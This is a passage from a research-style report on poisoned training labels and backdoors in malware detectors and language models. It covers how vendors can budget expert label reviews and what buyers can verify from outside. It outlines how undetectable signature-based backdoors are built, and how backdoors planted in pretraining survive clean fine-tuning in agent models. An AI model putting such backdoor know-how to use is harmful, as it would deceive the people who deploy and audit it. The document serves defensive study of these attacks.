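The accuracy loss also depends on how much clean data the vendor has. On models with no backdoor, fine-pruning lowered accuracy by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points when the defender had all of it. Paying people to build a larger verified set can therefore reduce the accuracy lost later.

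These experiments used small image classifiers and tested defences that repair models, not label audits. But Lan and colleagues found that a label filter can also harm a clean model. A vendor should run its filter on data it has good reason to trust before estimating how much the filter lowers accuracy.

### The attacker's smaller bill

If an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned files, a larger training set raises the vendor's cost of finding one but not the cost of the attack. Suppose the attacker needs 250 files and spends $10 on each, for a total of $2,500. In a set of a million files, the vendor needs about 12,000 random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned file. At ten minutes each, those checks cost $100,000. In a set of 10 million files, the attack would still cost $2,500, but the vendor would need ten times as many checks, at a cost of $1 million.

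The vendor's cost is proportional to *N*/*k*, where *k* is the number of poisoned files. An attacker who needs only half as many files therefore halves the cost of the attack and doubles the cost of finding it. Anand makes a similar point about language models, whose training data is so large and varied that a few hundred documents can easily escape notice.

The attack isn't always this cheap. Kaspersky's detection rate works out to about 190 million malicious files a year. If a vendor trained on a random million of them, an attacker would have to submit about 48,000 poisoned files to expect 250 to be chosen. At $10 each, the attack would cost about $480,000. Software can produce variants of a file for far less, but tens of thousands of similar files are easier to notice.

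### Whether cheaper software closes the gap

At Choi's price, a language model can now read all one million files for $3,390, about a thirtieth of the cost of 12,000 human checks and not much more than the assumed cost of the attack. Kaspersky's daily count of new malware rose by only about 4% from 2025 to 2026, so a modest annual fall in token prices would offset the growth.

Software can also read less of each file. *MalTotal* extracted only the code relevant to a verdict from 2,168 software projects. The extraction took less than 100 seconds in total and reduced the number of tokens by 94%, from over 300 million when reading file by file to 19.2 million.

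However, cheaper tokens do little to reduce the cost of false flags. Suppose all million files are labelled "benign" and the reviewer has Gemma's false-flag rate of 1.7%. It would flag about 17,000 correct labels, and having people settle these would cost roughly $142,000. Even if the model were free, the total cost would fall by only about 2%. The false-flag rate would have to fall to about 0.04% for the human work to cost no more than the $3,390 spent on reading.

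The gap would narrow much further if agents could settle the flags too. At 10 cents each, settling 17,000 flags would cost $1,700, bringing the whole review to about $5,000. This works only if the agents are accurate on disputed files, which are harder than average. Project Ire missed most of the malware among Microsoft's hard files in 2025. Newer agents may be much better, but a vendor would need to test them on its own disputed files before relying on them.

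Spending more on software doesn't always improve accuracy much either. *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* (2026) added a language-model reviewer to an automated ransomware detector and used it on 31.1% of 12,439 cases. The average cost per case roughly doubled, from 6.65 to 14.07 in the study's own units, and the average decision took 6.6 seconds instead of 0.1. The F1 score rose by 0.41 percentage points. These results come from a single run, and a reviewer would have more errors to correct if the first detector were weaker.

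## Spending a limited review budget where it counts

A vendor's review budget is the number of files its experts can examine closely in a given period. This section assumes 100 reviews a day, or about 17 hours of work at ten minutes each. At that pace, one analyst would review 48 files in an eight-hour day. *SEED* (Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues, 2026) puts a typical analyst's capacity higher, at about 80. If 10,000 new files arrive every day, 99% of them will enter the training set without an expert review, so the vendor has to choose the other 1% carefully.

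### Ways to choose

The simplest rule is to review the sources the vendor trusts least. The number of wrong labels found per review is the share of wrong labels in the source times the reviewer's recall. In the earlier audit example, 10% of the labels in the community collection were wrong, compared with 2% elsewhere, so reviews there find five times as many errors. But most of those errors may be honest mistakes, and an attacker may prefer a source the vendor trusts.

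Another approach is to let the detector choose. In active learning, software picks the files whose labels would probably teach the detector most, experts label them, and the vendor retrains. The usual choice is the files about which the detector is least certain. If *p* is the predicted chance that a file is malicious, these are the files with the lowest value of

|2*p* − 1|,

which is 0 at *p* = 0.5 and 1 when the detector is sure.

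Ranking files by the detector's uncertainty is a poor way to find flipped labels. In the earlier example of ten files, the detector is least certain about files 60, 70 and 75, which are all correctly labelled. File 80, the malware that an attacker labelled "benign", ties for fourth because the detector is fairly sure that it is malicious. Ranking by loss puts file 80 first. A vendor should therefore use uncertainty to choose files for training the detector, and a suspicion score such as loss to choose labels to check.

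Experts can also use cluster labelling, in which software groups similar files, an analyst examines one file per group, and the whole group gets that file's label. The accuracy of the labels depends on the grouping. In *MOTIF*, Joyce and colleagues tested several quick ways of grouping 3,095 malicious Windows programs whose families were known from expert reports. One of them, Imphash, groups programs that import the same functions in the same order. It had a precision of 87%, which here measures how well it keeps different families apart, and a recall of 38%, which measures how well it keeps each family together. A stricter method, peHash, had a precision of 99.8% and a recall of 26%. The stricter method is safer for spreading labels, but it splits families into more groups, so analysts have to review more files.

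All the files in that test were malicious, so it doesn't show how often a group mixes malware with harmless software. Mixed groups matter for copies of popular apps. If an analyst labels the genuine app "benign" and the software applies that label to everything similar, it will correct the labels of spoofed copies that antivirus engines wrongly flagged, but it will also mislabel as benign any copy that hides real malware. The vendor can reduce this risk by reviewing a second file from each large group, preferably from a different submitter.

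Finally, the vendor can review only new files and files whose labels have changed. Suppose it reviews 100 of each day's 10,000 new files at random. Each poisoned file has a 1% chance of review, whether the attacker sends 250 of them in one day or spreads them over a year. With a perfect reviewer, the chance of missing all 250 is 0.99^250, or about 8%.

Sampling only new files finds no more poison per review than sampling the whole collection, but the vendor never pays twice to review the same file under the same label and can catch poison before training on it. The vendor needs to record which files its experts have reviewed and under which label. A file should return to the queue if later antivirus verdicts change its label. Poison that entered the collection before the checks began will stay there unless the vendor also audits the old data.

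### Eighty reviews a day

Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015) reported the founding experiment on review budgets for malware detection in *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*. They used 1.1 million programs that people had submitted to VirusTotal from January 2012 to June 2014. They first trained the detector on the first year's programs, then retrained it every week and tested it on the following week's programs.

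Each week, their system labelled the training files in four steps:

1. Label a file "malicious" if the antivirus engines agree that it is.
2. Apply the current detector to the remaining files, and label those with very high scores "malicious" too.
3. Send the highest-scoring files that are still left to the reviewer, up to the budget.
4. Label everything else "benign".

Step 3 selects likely malware that would otherwise be labeled "benign", so a review has a good chance of changing the label. With 80 reviews a day and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the whole system's detection rate was 17 percentage points higher than that of a system that sent the reviewer the files whose classification was most uncertain.

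The table gives the share of malware the detector caught with its cutoff set so that 0.5% of harmless files caused a false alarm.

| Reviews per day, on average | Malware caught |
|---|---|
| None | 72% |
| 10, all correct | 77% |
| 80, all correct | 89% |
| 80, by reviewers who make mistakes | 82% |

The first ten daily reviews added five points, or half a point each. The next 70 added 12 points, or less than a fifth of a point each, and reviews beyond 80 a day added little. With 80 reviews a day, the system also caught 42% of the malware that no engine had detected when it first appeared.

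The researchers simulated the reviews with antivirus scans run at least eight months after a file first appeared, and no analyst reviewed any of these files. A file counted as malicious if at least four of 32 engines flagged it. The 89% is therefore the result for a reviewer who already knows how antivirus engines will classify a file months later.

To get the 82% figure, the researchers had the simulated reviewer make random mistakes, so that it recognised 90% of the malware and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless files. Real reviewers may do worse. They also make some of the same mistakes as each other, as the experts in Aonzo and colleagues' malware game did, and random errors don't reproduce that pattern.

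Eighty reviews a day also covered a fairly large share of the data, roughly 7% of the 1,200 or so files added each day on average. Reviewing the same share of the 522,000 malicious files Kaspersky detects each day would take about 35,000 reviews. Miller and colleagues accept that a larger collection may need more reviews, but suggest a company could train on only part of its data. Their 1.1 million files were about 1% of what VirusTotal received in those years.

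### Labels from the future

The same study found a common error in tests of malware detectors. Researchers often collect files over several years, look up all the labels at the end, and use those labels for both training and testing. They therefore train the detector on information that nobody had when the files were collected.

Suppose no engine flags a new piece of malware when it appears in week 1, and a close variant follows in week 2. A vendor would train on the first file as benign and probably miss the variant. A researcher who looks up the labels a year later would train on the first file as malicious, and the researcher's detector would catch the variant easily.

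The detector of Miller and colleagues caught 72% of the malware at a false-alarm rate of 0.5% with the labels available at the time. With labels from a later date, the measured detection rate rose to 91%, although the detector and the files were the same. A vendor that tests its review process on old data should therefore use the labels as they stood on each date, which is another reason to keep dated antivirus verdicts.

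Correcting labels sooner recovers part of the difference. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector caught 76% of the malware with the labels available at the time. It caught 80% when the researchers revealed each file's final label after four weeks, and 84% when they revealed it after one week. The 80% and 84% figures are upper limits, since some malware stays undetected for much longer than a month.

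### Label budgets in 2026

More than ten years later, choosing a few files for experts to label is still the main answer to changing malware, according to *Trident* (2026), which also calls this approach costly and slow. In *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026) compared eight selection rules on EMBER, a collection of 1.5 million Windows programs in monthly batches, and ELSA, which contains Android apps in quarterly batches. They labelled 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of each new batch and retrained.

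The table shows the share of Windows malware that a random forest caught at a 1% false alarm rate. Without retraining it caught 56.6%, and with every file labelled it caught 86.7%.

| How files were chosen | 1% labelled | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 67.0 | 72.4 | 75.1 | 79.0 |
| Most uncertain | 59.4 | 63.0 | 78.2 | 85.5 |
| Uncertain and varied (BADGE) | 69.0 | 73.5 | 79.6 | 84.8 |
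| Least like files already chosen (CoreSet) | 55.7 | 56.0 | 64.7 | 73.2 |

With 10% of the labels, the better rules did almost as well as labelling everything. The Android results were similar, and a linear model trained with BADGE did slightly better than one trained on all the labels (83.5% against 82.2%). But 10% of EMBER is up to 150,000 files, or 25,000 hours of work at ten minutes per file.

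The choice of rule matters most when the budget is small. At budgets of 1% and 2%, picking the Windows files the detector was least certain about was clearly worse than picking at random, and CoreSet was slightly worse than not retraining at all. The researchers suggest that a few unusual files can skew the detector. BADGE partly avoids this by choosing files that are both uncertain and different from one another. It beat random selection at every budget in both collections.

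Minnei and colleagues also tried updating the detector without experts, by treating its most confident predictions as labels. On Windows files, this lowered the share of malware caught from 56.6% to between 47% and 52%, because the detector trained on its own mistakes. But adding a modest number of these automatic labels helped when experts had first labelled 1% or 2% of the batch.

SEED works with much smaller budgets, between 50 and 250 expert labels a month. It compares each new file with the stored benign and malicious files, then uses half the budget on the files closest to the benign group and half on those closest to the malicious group. The most distant files were mostly harmless, and labelling them made the detector worse at finding malware, though Amalapuram and colleagues had expected them to be more useful.

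The next table shows how well SEED ranked new malware above harmless files. The score is a combined measure of precision and recall across all possible cutoffs, averaged over the test months, and a perfect score is 1. Before the test period, SEED had labels for only 20% of its training files.

| Collection | 50 labels a month | 100 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BODMAS (Windows) | 0.793 | 0.810 | 0.810 |
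| AndroZoo (Android) | 0.839 | 0.855 | 0.878 |
| APIGraph (Android) | 0.915 | 0.930 | 0.944 |

Increasing the budget fivefold produced only modest gains on Android and no clear gain on Windows, where results for the same budget often varied by 0.03 or more between runs. With 100 labels a month, an earlier method called HCL scored 0.613 on BODMAS when it also started from 20% of the labels, but on APIGraph it scored 0.948, slightly higher than SEED.

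These studies address malware that changes over time, and none tested against an attacker who poisons the training data. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) makes the related criticism that the continual-learning methods it reviews do not address robustness to attack.

Amalapuram and colleagues tested random label flips, which was the closest they came to testing poisoning. On APIGraph, SEED's score fell from 0.930 to 0.848 with 10% of the new labels flipped, and to 0.455 with 40% flipped. Delaying the use of new labels by a month raised those scores to 0.913 and 0.889. The delay relies on labels becoming more accurate with time, as antivirus verdicts often do. It would not help with a label that a dishonest employee had changed in the vendor's own database, because no later scan would correct it.

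### When the attacker can guess which files will be reviewed

An attacker who knows the selection rule can try to avoid review. In the system of Miller and colleagues, only files that the antivirus engines have not detected can reach the reviewer. This rule was reasonable because, among files scanned more than once, 29.6% gained at least five detections between the first scan and the last, while only 0.25% lost that many. But it assumes that nobody has manipulated the "malicious" verdicts. A label-spoofing attack, which makes engines flag harmless apps, would put wrong labels into the training set without any review.

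Other attackers may want their files reviewed. The files in a clean-label backdoor attack are correctly labeled, so a competent reviewer will confirm the labels and the files will go into training. In the 2015 system, a file that a reviewer had confirmed as benign counted ten times as much in training as an ordinary benign file. An attacker who could make harmless files look suspicious might therefore strengthen the attack by getting them reviewed, although the researchers did not test this.

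Experiments on images show that an attacker can strongly influence the selection. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning* (2021), researchers mixed 500 poisoned images into a much larger set of clean ones and let an active learner choose 500 images for labelling. It chose all 500 poisoned images, while random selection would have chosen about 13% of them. The model's accuracy fell by up to 50 percentage points.

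Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, made the model uncertain about poisoned images so that it would select them. Their backdoors succeeded up to 94% of the time with 0.5% to 1% of the data poisoned, and human annotators did not notice the changes. Neither study involved malware, where an attacker also has to keep the program working.

The main defence is to choose examples for review unpredictably. Always choosing the most uncertain example helps the attacker, according to *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review of defences. In *Adversarial Learning*, Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017) tested switching at random between several selection rules. This defeated their attack on a simple two-class model without significantly reducing accuracy or requiring many extra labels, mainly because the attacker's examples reached the reviewer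 less often.

That result applies to attackers who want their files reviewed. The vendor also needs some purely random checks against attackers who want to avoid review, because they can't change a file to lower its chance of being drawn. An attacker could still waste the rest of the budget by submitting hundreds of odd but harmless files. Reviewing only one or two files per cluster and limiting the number of reviews per submitter would reduce the damage.

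### Spreading a few verdicts with SAGE

Reviewers can check only a small part of the data, but software can compare the remaining files with the checked ones. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) does this for clean-label poisoning. An expert first confirms a few examples as clean and a few as poisoned. The labels are correct in both groups, so the expert has to judge whether someone has tampered with an example.

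SAGE turns each image into a list of numbers, *z*, using a neural network trained on a separate image collection. It measures the similarity of two images *i* and *j* by the angle between their lists:

sim(*i*, *j*) = (*z_i* · *z_j*) / (‖*z_i*‖ ‖*z_j*‖).

The poison score of an unchecked image *i* is a weighted average of the expert's verdicts:

score(*i*) = Σ*_j* exp(*τ* sim(*i*, *j*)) *g_j* / Σ*_j* exp(*τ* sim(*i*, *j*)).

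The sums run over the verified examples, and *g_j* is 1 for a poisoned example and 0 for a clean one. *τ* controls how much more weight close examples get. SAGE deletes every image that scores 0.5 or more.

Suppose *τ* is 13 and there are three verified examples, one poisoned and two clean. An unchecked image has a similarity of 0.9 to the poisoned example, and of 0.8 and 0.7 to the clean ones. The weights are about 120,600, 32,900 and 9,000, so the score is 120,600/162,500, or 0.74, and SAGE deletes the image. If the similarity were 0.8 to the poisoned example and 0.9 to the closer clean one, the score would be 0.20 and SAGE would keep the image.

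The main tests used CIFAR-10, with 500 poisoned images among 50,000. The verified set had only 22 images, with two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned images. The researchers tried three attacks, each designed to make the model misclassify one chosen image, at three strengths. For every combination of attack and strength, SAGE found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images. It deleted between 1.5% and 2% of the data, and 35% to 51% of the deleted images were clean. After retraining, the attacks succeeded in at most 5% of trials, compared with 15% to 100% before.

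A competing method, EPIC, also reduced the success rate of one of these attacks to 5%, but it deleted about 20,000 images, while SAGE deleted about 900. SAGE still lowered the model's accuracy by 0.3 to 5.1 percentage points. The largest drops came under an attack where accuracy fell by several points with every defence in the comparison.

SAGE did less well in other tests. On a larger collection, Tiny ImageNet, it found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, although the attack's success rate still fell from 30% to 10%. Against four clean-label backdoors, it cut success rates from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. The results also depended heavily on which verified clean examples SAGE used. In one comparison, it deleted about 200 clean images when those examples covered all classes equally, and 1,500 to 2,200 when the researchers drew them without regard to class.

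The hardest part for a vendor may be finding the two poisoned examples. In the experiments, the researchers already knew which images were poisoned. If 1% of the data is poisoned, a perfect reviewer has to check about 200 random images to find two. The professional annotators in the study by Zeng and colleagues missed over 86% of this kind of poison, so they would have to check more than 1,400. With 250 poisoned files in a million, even a perfect reviewer would have to check about 8,000. SAGE is therefore most useful after an investigation of a successful attack has found a few poisoned files.

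Han and colleagues tested the method only on images. They did not test what happens if a poisoned example gets into the clean part of the verified set. Such contamination has ruined other defences. They also did not test the method against attackers who adapt to it, for example by making the poisoned files less alike. A malware vendor would also need measurements that place tampered programs close together, and nobody has shown that such measurements exist.

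### Dividing 100 daily reviews

A vendor can combine random checks, checks of ranked suspects and checks of new sources. Suppose 10,000 files arrive each day, 500 of them from a new feed. An attacker adds 250 mislabelled files over several weeks, and reviewers recognise 80% of the mislabelled files they see. The suspicion ranking puts 20% of an ordinary attacker's files among each day's top 50 suspects and 30% among the top 100. A careful attacker knows the ranking and keeps every file off the list.

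The table compares three ways of spending the budget. Each cell gives the chance of finding at least one of the 250 files, followed by the average number found.

| Daily reviews | Ordinary attacker, established sources | Careful attacker, new feed | Careful attacker, established sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random | 87%; 2 files | 87%; 2 files | 87%; 2 files |
| 100 top suspects | over 99%; 60 files | 0%; none | 0%; none |
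| 30 random, 50 top suspects, 20 from the new feed | over 99%; 40 files | over 99%; 9 files | 45%; 0.6 files |

The mixed plan catches fewer of the files that the ranking would flag, but it gives the vendor a chance of catching an attacker who has evaded the ranking. The 20 reviews of the new feed are especially useful because they cover 4% of its files, while the 30 random reviews cover only 0.3% of all files. The plan is weakest against a careful attacker who uses an established source. Moving 20 reviews from the suspect files to the random sample would raise the chance of catching that attacker from 45% to 63%, and reviewers using the ranking would still find at least 24 of an ordinary attacker's files. A vendor that expects skilled attackers should probably make that change.

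The vendor should draw the random files before it looks at the ranking and keep the two sets of results separate. Only the random files give a fair estimate of how many labels are wrong overall, because the ranked files are chosen for labels that look wrong. Thirty random files a day make 900 a month. If all 900 labels were right, the vendor could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.33% of that month's labels were wrong.

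After 15 days, the vendor will have reviewed 300 files from the new feed. If it has found no wrong labels, the feed's error rate is probably below 1%, and the vendor can move most of the 20 daily reviews to the next new source. It should keep a few on this feed, because an attacker can submit honest files for two weeks before sending the first poisoned one.

If a reviewer finds a file that looks deliberately mislabelled, the next day's 50 suspect reviews should go to related files instead.

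## Why a buyer of a security product usually cannot run these checks

A vendor can decide how to use 100 reviews a day because it has the training files and their labels. A company that buys the finished detector gets a program or an online service that returns a verdict on each file, along with some settings and release notes that describe each update, but it doesn't get the training files or their labels.

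### What each check requires

| Check | What it requires | What a typical buyer has |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing labels to their sources | Records of who supplied each file and label, and when | Release notes, which may mention broad kinds of data |
| Random label audit | Training files, labels and reviewers | Verdicts on its own files |
| Ranking labels by suspicion | Training files or their measurements, labels, and usually a model trained on other data | Verdicts, sometimes with a confidence score |
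| Second review | The files in question and people or software to judge them | Perhaps its own analysts, but no training files to give them |
| Scanning the model for a backdoor | Model weights, ideally with an untampered copy for comparison | A model it can query but not open |
| Removing poison | Training files, labels and the ability to retrain | Settings that block or allow particular files |
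| Checking that the removal worked | The ability to retrain, and a planted test attack | Release notes announcing a new version |

The weights in the table are the model's parameters. Part of a detector often runs on the buyer's own computers, so the weights may be stored there. But vendors commonly encrypt them and forbid reverse engineering in their licences.

Verdicts are a poor substitute for labels because the buyer can't trace a wrong verdict back to the label that caused it. With the simple detector that measures only how much of a file is compressed, a buyer could work out that the cutoff is 75 by submitting files with different scores. In the earlier example, an attacker moved the cutoff from 50 to 75 by flipping one label. But correctly labeled training files would give the same cutoff if the most compressed harmless file scored 70 and the least compressed malware scored 80. The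 buyer can't tell which happened without seeing the training files.

The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* recommends looking at the whole supply chain, from the raw data to the model in operation, but the buyer of a security product sees only the end of that chain.

### What vendors publish and what they withhold

Microsoft's account of MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, a language model for security work, is an example of how much a large vendor discloses. Dan Goodin reported in Ars Technica that the company describes the model as built in-house "on the highest quality data". The data reflects decades of fixing vulnerabilities and responding to security incidents. Microsoft also says it processes more than a trillion security signals a day and gains insights from 1.6 million customers.

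A buyer can't judge the training labels from these figures. It would need to know how many training examples there are, which sources supplied them, how many labels were independently confirmed, and how many errors the last audit found. Other published numbers don't show where the labels came from either. Kaspersky's 522,000 malicious files a day is a count of detections, and Microsoft's results for Project Ire measure how well an agent classifies files. These are only two companies, and other vendors may disclose more.

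Vendors likely have four reasons for withholding the rest. The most obvious is competition. At ten minutes per file and $50 an hour, a million expert labels cost about $8.3 million, and a rival that obtained them could train a similar detector without paying for the work. Vendors have some reason to worry about this, because antivirus companies have been accusing one another of copying verdicts since at least 2010.

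Vendors also have to protect their customers' privacy. A suspicious file from a customer's computer may be a confidential document or a program that the customer wrote for internal use. Other customers should not be able to read it, even to check its label.

Much of the remaining data isn't the vendor's to share. It may come from VirusTotal or another feed under a licence that restricts redistribution, and many of the harmless files are commercial programs that belong to their makers. The invented vendor with 10,000 files gets 60% of its labels through VirusTotal. If its licence forbids sharing them, a buyer could audit at most 40% of the labels, and would miss those from the source that outsiders can most easily influence.

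Finally, disclosure could help attackers. They could learn where to submit files from a list of sources, and how many antivirus engines they have to mislead from the voting threshold. Dey and Islam's simulated attacker, for example, used the defender's scoring software to evade the class-average audit. However, keeping the choice of audit secret didn't clearly help in their tests, and an attacker can guess that a vendor uses VirusTotal. The risk is therefore a much better reason to withhold individual files and exact rules than to withhold summary figures. A vendor could publish the size of its last label audit and the error rate it found without revealing any file, customer or source.

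### What a test from outside can find

A buyer can still test the product on files it collects itself. If the detector catches all of 10,000 malicious files, the buyer can say with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, that the detector misses fewer than about 0.03% of such files. This result applies only to files like those in the test. If the buyer used well-known malware from past years, it has learned little about how the detector will handle next month's malware.

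The test also does not measure how the detector treats files that carry an unknown trigger. Suppose an attacker has planted a backdoor that makes the detector pass any file containing a certain string of eight lowercase letters. There are about 209 billion such strings, and the 10,000 test files will almost certainly not contain the right string unless they include the attacker's own malware. A buyer that tried a million strings a day would need up to 572 years to try them all, and would first have to know that the trigger is a string of eight lowercase letters.

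The buyer also needs correct labels for its test files, which is the same problem the vendor had. If both take their labels from the same antivirus engines, a mistake by those engines will appear in both the training set and the test. The detector will repeat the mistake, and the buyer will count the detector's answer as correct.

Outside tests do find some kinds of poisoning. An attack that lowers overall accuracy should show up in a large test with reliable labels. A buyer may also notice an attack that makes the detector block a popular program, since employees will complain when it stops working. For example, any company that used TikTok would quickly have noticed the label spoofing that Lan and colleagues simulated. Malware that a backdoor lets through is much harder to notice because the attacker wants it to go unseen.

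### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

A larger test may not solve the problem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can build a backdoor that no feasible amount of outside testing will find. In the paper's example, a bank pays another company to train a model that approves loans. The bank can easily measure the model's accuracy on a sample of applications. But the company may have built in a secret way to get any loan approved, such as changing the last few digits of the amount requested, and it can sell this service to applicants.

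In the formal version, the model *h̃* answers +1 or −1. The trainer keeps a secret key, which lets it change any input *x* into a very similar input *x′* such that

*h̃*(*x′*) = −*h̃*(*x*).

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish *h̃* from an honestly trained model. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, which rules out trying every possible key.

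The paper has two main results, for defenders with different access. One covers a defender who can only submit inputs and read the answers, which is the position of most buyers. It works for any classifier and relies on digital signatures, the same technology that software makers use to sign their programs. Anyone can check a signature, but only the holder of a secret key can produce one. In outline, the construction has three steps:

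1. The trainer takes an ordinary classifier and adds a hidden check for a valid signature in minor details of the input.
2. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it gives the ordinary answer.
3. To use the backdoor, someone with the secret key writes a valid signature into those details.

If nobody can forge the signatures, nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ, so testing 10 billion files would be no more useful than testing 10,000. Even a defender who has copies of inputs that set off the backdoor can't make another such input.

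The other result covers a defender who has the model's full description and its training data. It applies to two fairly simple kinds of model, those that use a method called random Fourier features and neural networks with a single hidden layer. Training them involves choosing many random numbers. The dishonest trainer follows the agreed method on the agreed data, but chooses numbers that look random and contain a hidden pattern. Under standard assumptions in cryptography and complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can find that pattern. All the training labels can be correct, so even a perfect audit of every label would find nothing wrong.

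### Why real backdoors may still be detectable

Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 paper proves only that some backdoors can be undetectable. Its result for arbitrary classifiers doesn't cover a defender who can open the model, where the signature check may be visible. The paper proves that a backdoor can stay hidden from such a defender only for two simple kinds of model, not for the large neural networks or decision trees that vendors often use.

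The attacker in the theorem also controls the training, which for a security product means the vendor, or an employee or intruder with access to its training systems. Someone who uploads mislabelled files to VirusTotal can't add a signature check or choose the vendor's random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues think that a backdoor planted through data poisoning would probably not meet their strict definition, because filters such as the spectral one can find traces of it.

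*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a more hopeful result for backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. The attacker has a rule for which inputs are triggers and relies on ordinary training to teach the model that rule from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training and learn the rule too. If no efficient method can learn the rule, poisoning can't install it in the model either.

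Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker could install the rule and the defender could reconstruct it when it depended on one secret position in the input. Neither did better than chance when the rule depended on a secret that made it cryptographically hard to learn.

This is little help to an ordinary buyer, because Kaneko assumes a defender who has the model's weights and a collection of inputs already sorted into triggers and non-triggers. A buyer who has never seen the backdoor triggered has no such collection. The proof also concerns working out the rule from examples, not detecting whether a model has a backdoor. A buyer may therefore find it impossible in practice to detect a backdoor from poisoned labels, even though the theorem on undetectable backdoors doesn't cover it.

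### Buyers who receive the weights

Organisations that download a model's weights and run it themselves, or fine-tune it on their own data, can do more checks than the buyer of a finished product, though more also needs checking. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can both lead to malicious activity, including running an attacker's code. Their article is about coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs.

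An organisation that fine-tunes a model can trace, sample, rank and review the examples it adds, just as a vendor can with its own data. It usually can't do this for the data behind the original model. Lohn (2021), in *Poison in the Well*, points out that developers who share a trained model don't always share its training data, and that a dishonest developer could supply a clean dataset in place of the poisoned one the model learned from, leaving the buyer to audit the wrong labels.

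Further training on clean data doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, researchers planted one in the pretraining data of small language models, then used only clean data to train the models as agents. The backdoor survived, and the agents behaved normally without the trigger. The attack became more successful as model size increased from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that their signature-based backdoor can also be built to survive further training.

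A buyer who has the weights can at least search the model itself for a backdoor. In February 2026, Microsoft described a scanner that looks for three signs of one in a language model. A backdoored model gives unusual attention to the trigger, tends to repeat pieces of the poisoned data when prompted in a certain way, and often responds to an incomplete version of the trigger. The scanner extracts text that the model has memorised, picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them as possible triggers. Microsoft found it effective, with few false alarms, on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

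The scanner doesn't work on a model that the buyer can reach only through an online interface. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and it may miss other backdoors. Microsoft has tried it only on language models, so it doesn't help the buyer of a malware detector built from decision trees.

A buyer can also compare the weights it received with the original ones. This would help against the neuron edits that Microsoft described in November 2026, which make large changes in a few places rather than the small changes throughout a model that ordinary fine-tuning makes. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports that Microsoft advises organisations to compare every checkpoint with its declared base model before use and after each update. Pogorelec also quotes a Microsoft researcher who warns that no scan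 can prove a model safe.

 

The comparison also works only if the original is clean. If an attacker poisoned the data before the developer trained the base model, both copies contain the same backdoor and the comparison shows no difference.

An organisation that runs a model in-house can also lose legal protection. The law firm Cooley warns in *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) that organisations hosting open-weight models themselves may lack the indemnities and technical safeguards that come with many hosted services. They may therefore be better able to look for a backdoor but have no one to seek compensation from if they miss one.

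### Leaving the checks to the vendor

Most buyers could reasonably say that checking labels is the vendor's job. The vendor has the files, the analysts and the computing power, and it can spread the cost over all its customers. A million files might require 12,000 random checks, which would cost about $100,000, or about six cents for each of 1.6 million customers. The vendor also has a commercial reason to get its labels right, because it loses business if its product misses malware or blocks legitimate programs.

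This is a good argument for having vendors do the work, but a weaker one for assuming they do enough. Commercial pressure is strongest where customers can see the results. If a vendor halves its label audits, it saves money immediately, and its customers may never notice. They may not notice a successful backdoor either, and even if they do, they may bear most of the loss. A company's interest in its reputation also doesn't stop a dishonest employee.

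Microsoft's review of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model it hosts for customers, shows the limits of a vendor's assurance. According to VPN Central's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware, backdoors*, the company put the model through security reviews, safety evaluations and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. But Microsoft also says that no scan can detect every malicious action, and tells customers to decide which model providers to trust. Pliny the Liberator reportedly backdoored DeepSeek R1 through public code repositories. If that report is right, a model can pass a large vendor's review with a backdoor in it.

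Buyers can observe some results of a vendor's checks. They can count false alarms on their own computers, time how long the vendor takes to correct them, and read what it publishes about past attacks. In the March 2013 attack, Microsoft's customers could see that its products were blocking a printer installer, but they learned about the specially made files that caused the mistake only because two employees later described them in public.

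## What a buyer can ask for and test instead

A buyer that can't see a vendor's training labels can still ask how the vendor checks them, test the product on its own files, audit the labels it supplies, and set up its systems to limit the damage from a poisoned model. The buyer should start with the questions, because the answers help it decide how much effort to put into the other steps.

### Asking the vendor for evidence

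The buyer should ask before signing or renewing a contract, while it still has some bargaining power. It should ask for numbers, since nobody can check a statement such as "we train on high-quality data".

| Question for the vendor | What a useful answer contains |
|---|---|
| Where do the labels come from? | Each kind of source, its share of the labels, and whether outsiders can add files to it |
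| How big was the last label audit, and what did it find? | The date, the number of labels in the sample, how the vendor chose them, and the number of errors |
| How many errors do the reviewers catch? | Recall on planted wrong labels, with separate figures for random flips and flips between similar files |
| How long does it take to correct a bad label? | The typical and slowest times from a report to a corrected model on customers' computers |
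| Can customers return to an earlier model? | How many old versions the vendor keeps, how long the switch takes, and who can order it |

A large vendor may not answer a small buyer's questions. The buyer can then include them in a tender or send them jointly with other customers. If the vendor refuses to answer, the buyer has to rely more on its own tests, though a refusal doesn't show that the labels are bad.

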